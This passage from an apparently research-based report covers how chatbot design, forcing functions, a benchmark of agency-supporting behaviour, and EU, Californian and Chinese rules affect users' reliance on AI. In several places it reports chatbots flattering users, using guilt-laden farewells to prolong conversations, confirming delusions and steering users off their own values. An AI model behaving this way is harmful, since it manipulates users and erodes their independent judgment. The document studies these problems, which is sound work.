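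Freire and colleagues describe subtler ways to "break the illusion", suggested by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. A company could explain, before the first conversation, how human-like cues affect people. It could also have the chatbot step out of character now and then, or regularly invite users to adjust its personality, as players do in role-playing games. The last idea might backfire, because people who designed their own avatar in Brandt and Wang's experiment felt more rapport with the chatbot.

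### Making people think first

Another approach changes when people can consult the chatbot, rather than the chatbot itself. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes someone stop and reason. The most common kind has users give their own answer before they see the AI's.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested whether people do better when invited to answer alone before consulting ChatGPT. They gave 130 British adults two puzzles that usually trick people, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch (switching wins two times out of three). People without AI got 33% of the answers right, those who could consult ChatGPT at once got 49%, and those invited to answer alone first got 67%. With about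 40 people in each AI group, the true gap between those two groups could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points.

The people who answered first improved when they saw the puzzle again with ChatGPT available. Their unaided answers were 38% right, close to the group without AI, so they had not become better at puzzles. These 39 people also sent ChatGPT 52 requests, compared with 26 from the 41 people who had immediate access, at least 15 of whom never asked anything. Trying the puzzle first may have left people less sure of their initial idea and more curious about the answer.

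In this experiment ChatGPT was always right, so asking it more often could only improve people's scores. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of an assistant's wrong answers, so a pause that sends more people to a faulty assistant could lower their scores. Hussein Keke and colleagues showed that friction can get people to use good advice, but did not test whether it helps them reject bad advice.

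Other studies tested that more directly, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, notes that making people commit to a judgment first has reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explaining the AI's recommendation. Explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task. But three forcing methods failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those most likely to rely on the AI.

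Whether starting alone helps also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. People had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, or not at all.

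When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who started alone. With 30 minutes, those who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra time greatly improved the essays of those who started alone but hardly helped those who began with the chatbot. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they would have had trouble noticing these effects. A compulsory delay before using a chatbot could therefore help a student with plenty of time but harm a tenant who has ten minutes to answer his landlord.

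Users may not like the methods that best reduce their overreliance on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing, along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work feel harder. But people rated another exercise, imagining a change to one step of the plan, as more helpful. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, and possibly worse. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on AI advice in which the methods that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating.

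Friction that only annoys users does not help. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments with random capital letters, shaking text and symbols in place of nouns, all of which were dropped because they made replies hard to read without directing users' attention to the task. Wu and colleagues, whose participants asked for more help when it was easier to get, suggest gentler measures, such as having users try the task first, delaying help or giving only a partial hint.

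Nearly all of this research concerns puzzles, essays and single decisions. *AI Watchdog* reports that no known study has tested forcing functions against manipulation that builds up over a long conversation. The worst cases in the Claude logs arose in such conversations, and it is unclear how "answer first" would apply to a man asking whether his neighbours are spying on him.

### Plainer chatbots

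If human-like cues cause harm, companies could remove them. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* calls for "non-anthropomorphic conversational AI", arguing that every chatbot could be less human-like by default without necessarily becoming less useful. *Tool or Companion?*, a paper on psychological harm, says companies should present chatbots as tools. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbot personality, recommends keeping the friendly interface but making it obvious that users are talking to a bot and adding safeguards.

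It isn't clear which cues to remove. In one experiment that Freire and colleagues review, a chatbot's replies used "I" instead of "the system", and people did not find it more human-like overall. This suggests that a ban on the word "I", though easy to enforce, would probably accomplish little. In another experiment, expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

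Changing how a chatbot looks may not help much either, at least for children. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) found ten studies in which sensible replies were enough for children to treat a chatbot as human-like, even though it appeared as something else, such as a tree, an emu or a lagoon. If conversation is the main thing that makes a chatbot seem human, companies can't remove it without making the chatbot less useful to people who can describe a problem but don't know the right search terms.

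Removing only warmth would have fewer drawbacks, but the evidence doesn't suggest it would help much. In the month-long British trial, the friendlier chatbots increased reliance only slightly and left average mental health unchanged. Users of the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse after saying goodbye, so coldness can also hurt. Because responses to human-like design seem to vary by country, a default that suits users in Japan may not suit users in Brazil.

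The case for plain design is stronger when it is selective. Freire and colleagues propose avoiding cues that imply more than the system needs to do its job, and being strictest in medicine, education, therapy and companionship. A travel assistant can have a cheerful name without much risk, but a companion that claims to be lonely is riskier because its users may act on the claim. Tech workers would have to apply this principle product by product, and they have had little guidance. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held discussions in late 2023 with 30 American tech workers, who had several competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. The researchers found no accepted industry standards for designing humanlike features or controlling their risks.

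### Scoring a model's support for agency

Companies also need a way to check whether a change to the model has helped. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon and colleagues), the source of the statistics example at the start of this report, scores six kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user writes | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request with a crucial fact missing | 24% |
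| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an odd personal value and something like money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph containing one false claim | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea for the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the chatbot become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33% |

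For each behaviour, an OpenAI model wrote 3,000 candidate messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity and took the most typical message from each group. The chatbot under test replies once to each of these 500 messages, and another OpenAI model, o3, marks each reply by subtracting points from ten. In the statistics example, the reply that explained everything lost 18 points and so scored zero, the minimum.

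Results varied widely between companies and between versions of the same product. Anthropic's models were the best on average at leaving big decisions to the user (60%), and xAI's were the worst (18%). But Anthropic's were also the worst at respecting unusual values (25%). For example, if a user cared enough about palindromes to give up money for them, Claude was likely to steer him back to the money. Models had become much better at asking clarifying questions, and the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on social boundaries in 2024, which shows that models could already refuse such relationships. Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 13% a year later.

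The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The swings between versions are the more lasting finding, because they suggest that support for agency doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable.

Because one AI may be unreliable at marking another, the researchers had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of online workers, but the low agreement among people also shows how much they differ on what supporting agency looks like.

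Some of the disagreement is about values. The test lowers a chatbot's score if it agrees to be someone's companion, but a lonely adult who wants a companion may reasonably think that a refusal disrespects his choice. The six behaviours can also conflict, since some involve doing what the user says and others involve pushing back. Sturgeon and colleagues warn companies against using the scores as targets. Each test is a single exchange, so a chatbot could score well and still confirm a user's delusion over fifty messages.

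### What companies have reason to adopt

Effective remedies tend to work against companies' interests. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, and also made people see the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for the campaign. Warnings about flattery made people less inclined to return without protecting their judgment. Users' ratings are not a reliable corrective, because people in the Claude logs often approved of replies that risked disempowering them. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that incentives may also explain why newer models stopped refusing close relationships.

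The strength of the pressure depends on how a company earns its money. A company that sells advertisements gains from every extra minute people spend on its app. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each message, so it gains more from renewals than from long conversations. That still rewards attachment, but not every trick for prolonging a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found that needy farewells can also put users off an app, so manipulation can hurt the company too. When a school buys an AI tutor, the customer is the school rather than the pupil who wants the answer. But Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report that researchers at a 2025 workshop worried that the wish to save money would push institutions towards full automation.

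Developers have adopted some remedies, mostly as optional features. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, and in August ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode work much like study mode. The best evidence for any of these remedies is the trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, in which teachers ran the lessons and chose when pupils used it.

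A pupil at home can switch study mode off as soon as it becomes annoying. The chess players couldn't resist a button they knew was bad for them, which suggests an optional mode will help most when somebody else, or the user's own firm decision, keeps it on. Favero and colleagues propose making this kind of support a basic ability of AI systems, under the motto "scaffold, do not substitute". Of the 49 Swiss pupils whose essays they read, 48 described AI as replacing people's effort, so the availability of study mode had evidently not changed how pupils saw the technology.

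Break reminders have weaker support, because heavy use of ChatGPT may be more a sign of unhappiness than a cause of it. If so, a reminder might reduce the time people spend on ChatGPT without making them any happier.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant rules. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule protects people only from being mistaken about what the system is. The evidence above suggests it will change little inside a chatbot app, where nearly everyone already knows. It could matter much more on a help line or in a sales chat, where customers may think they are talking to staff, as in the sales experiment that Marchegiani cites.

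Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot built to talk confused pensioners out of their savings would clearly be covered. A companion chatbot that uses guilt to keep someone talking for another minute would probably not do enough harm. The ban is also hard to apply to flattery that is a by-product of training that nobody designed to manipulate people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's separate rules on political advertising. Those rules do not cover chatbots, but they require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data, to explain how they chose their audience.

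California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. The reminders protect accurate beliefs and, to a small extent, users' ability to stop using the chatbot. The crisis procedure protects users' lives, on which every other part of their agency depends. New York also requires reminders. The objection by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo applies to both states' laws, and most strongly to isolated teenagers.

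China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and the final wording may differ. The draft went further than the American and European laws by treating dependence itself as a harm. It would forbid providers from designing products with the goal of replacing people's social lives, and require them to step in when users show signs of dependence or addiction. Providers would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and let people leave without obstruction. This last duty targets manipulative farewells and protects a user's ability to leave when she has said she will. The duty to detect dependence is more troubling, because a company can do it only by monitoring users' emotions closely. It is a small example of what Schliesser fears, that the remedy for deceptive machines will be more surveillance.

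None of these laws does much for lasting ability. A legislature could require chatbots to give hints before answers, but that rule would also apply to adults who can already solve the problem and just want the answer. Viberg and colleagues describe a workshop where researchers who favoured some constraints on AI in education could not settle whose values should decide them. A school can at least choose constraints for its own pupils, and it can test those pupils without the chatbot to see whether it chose well.
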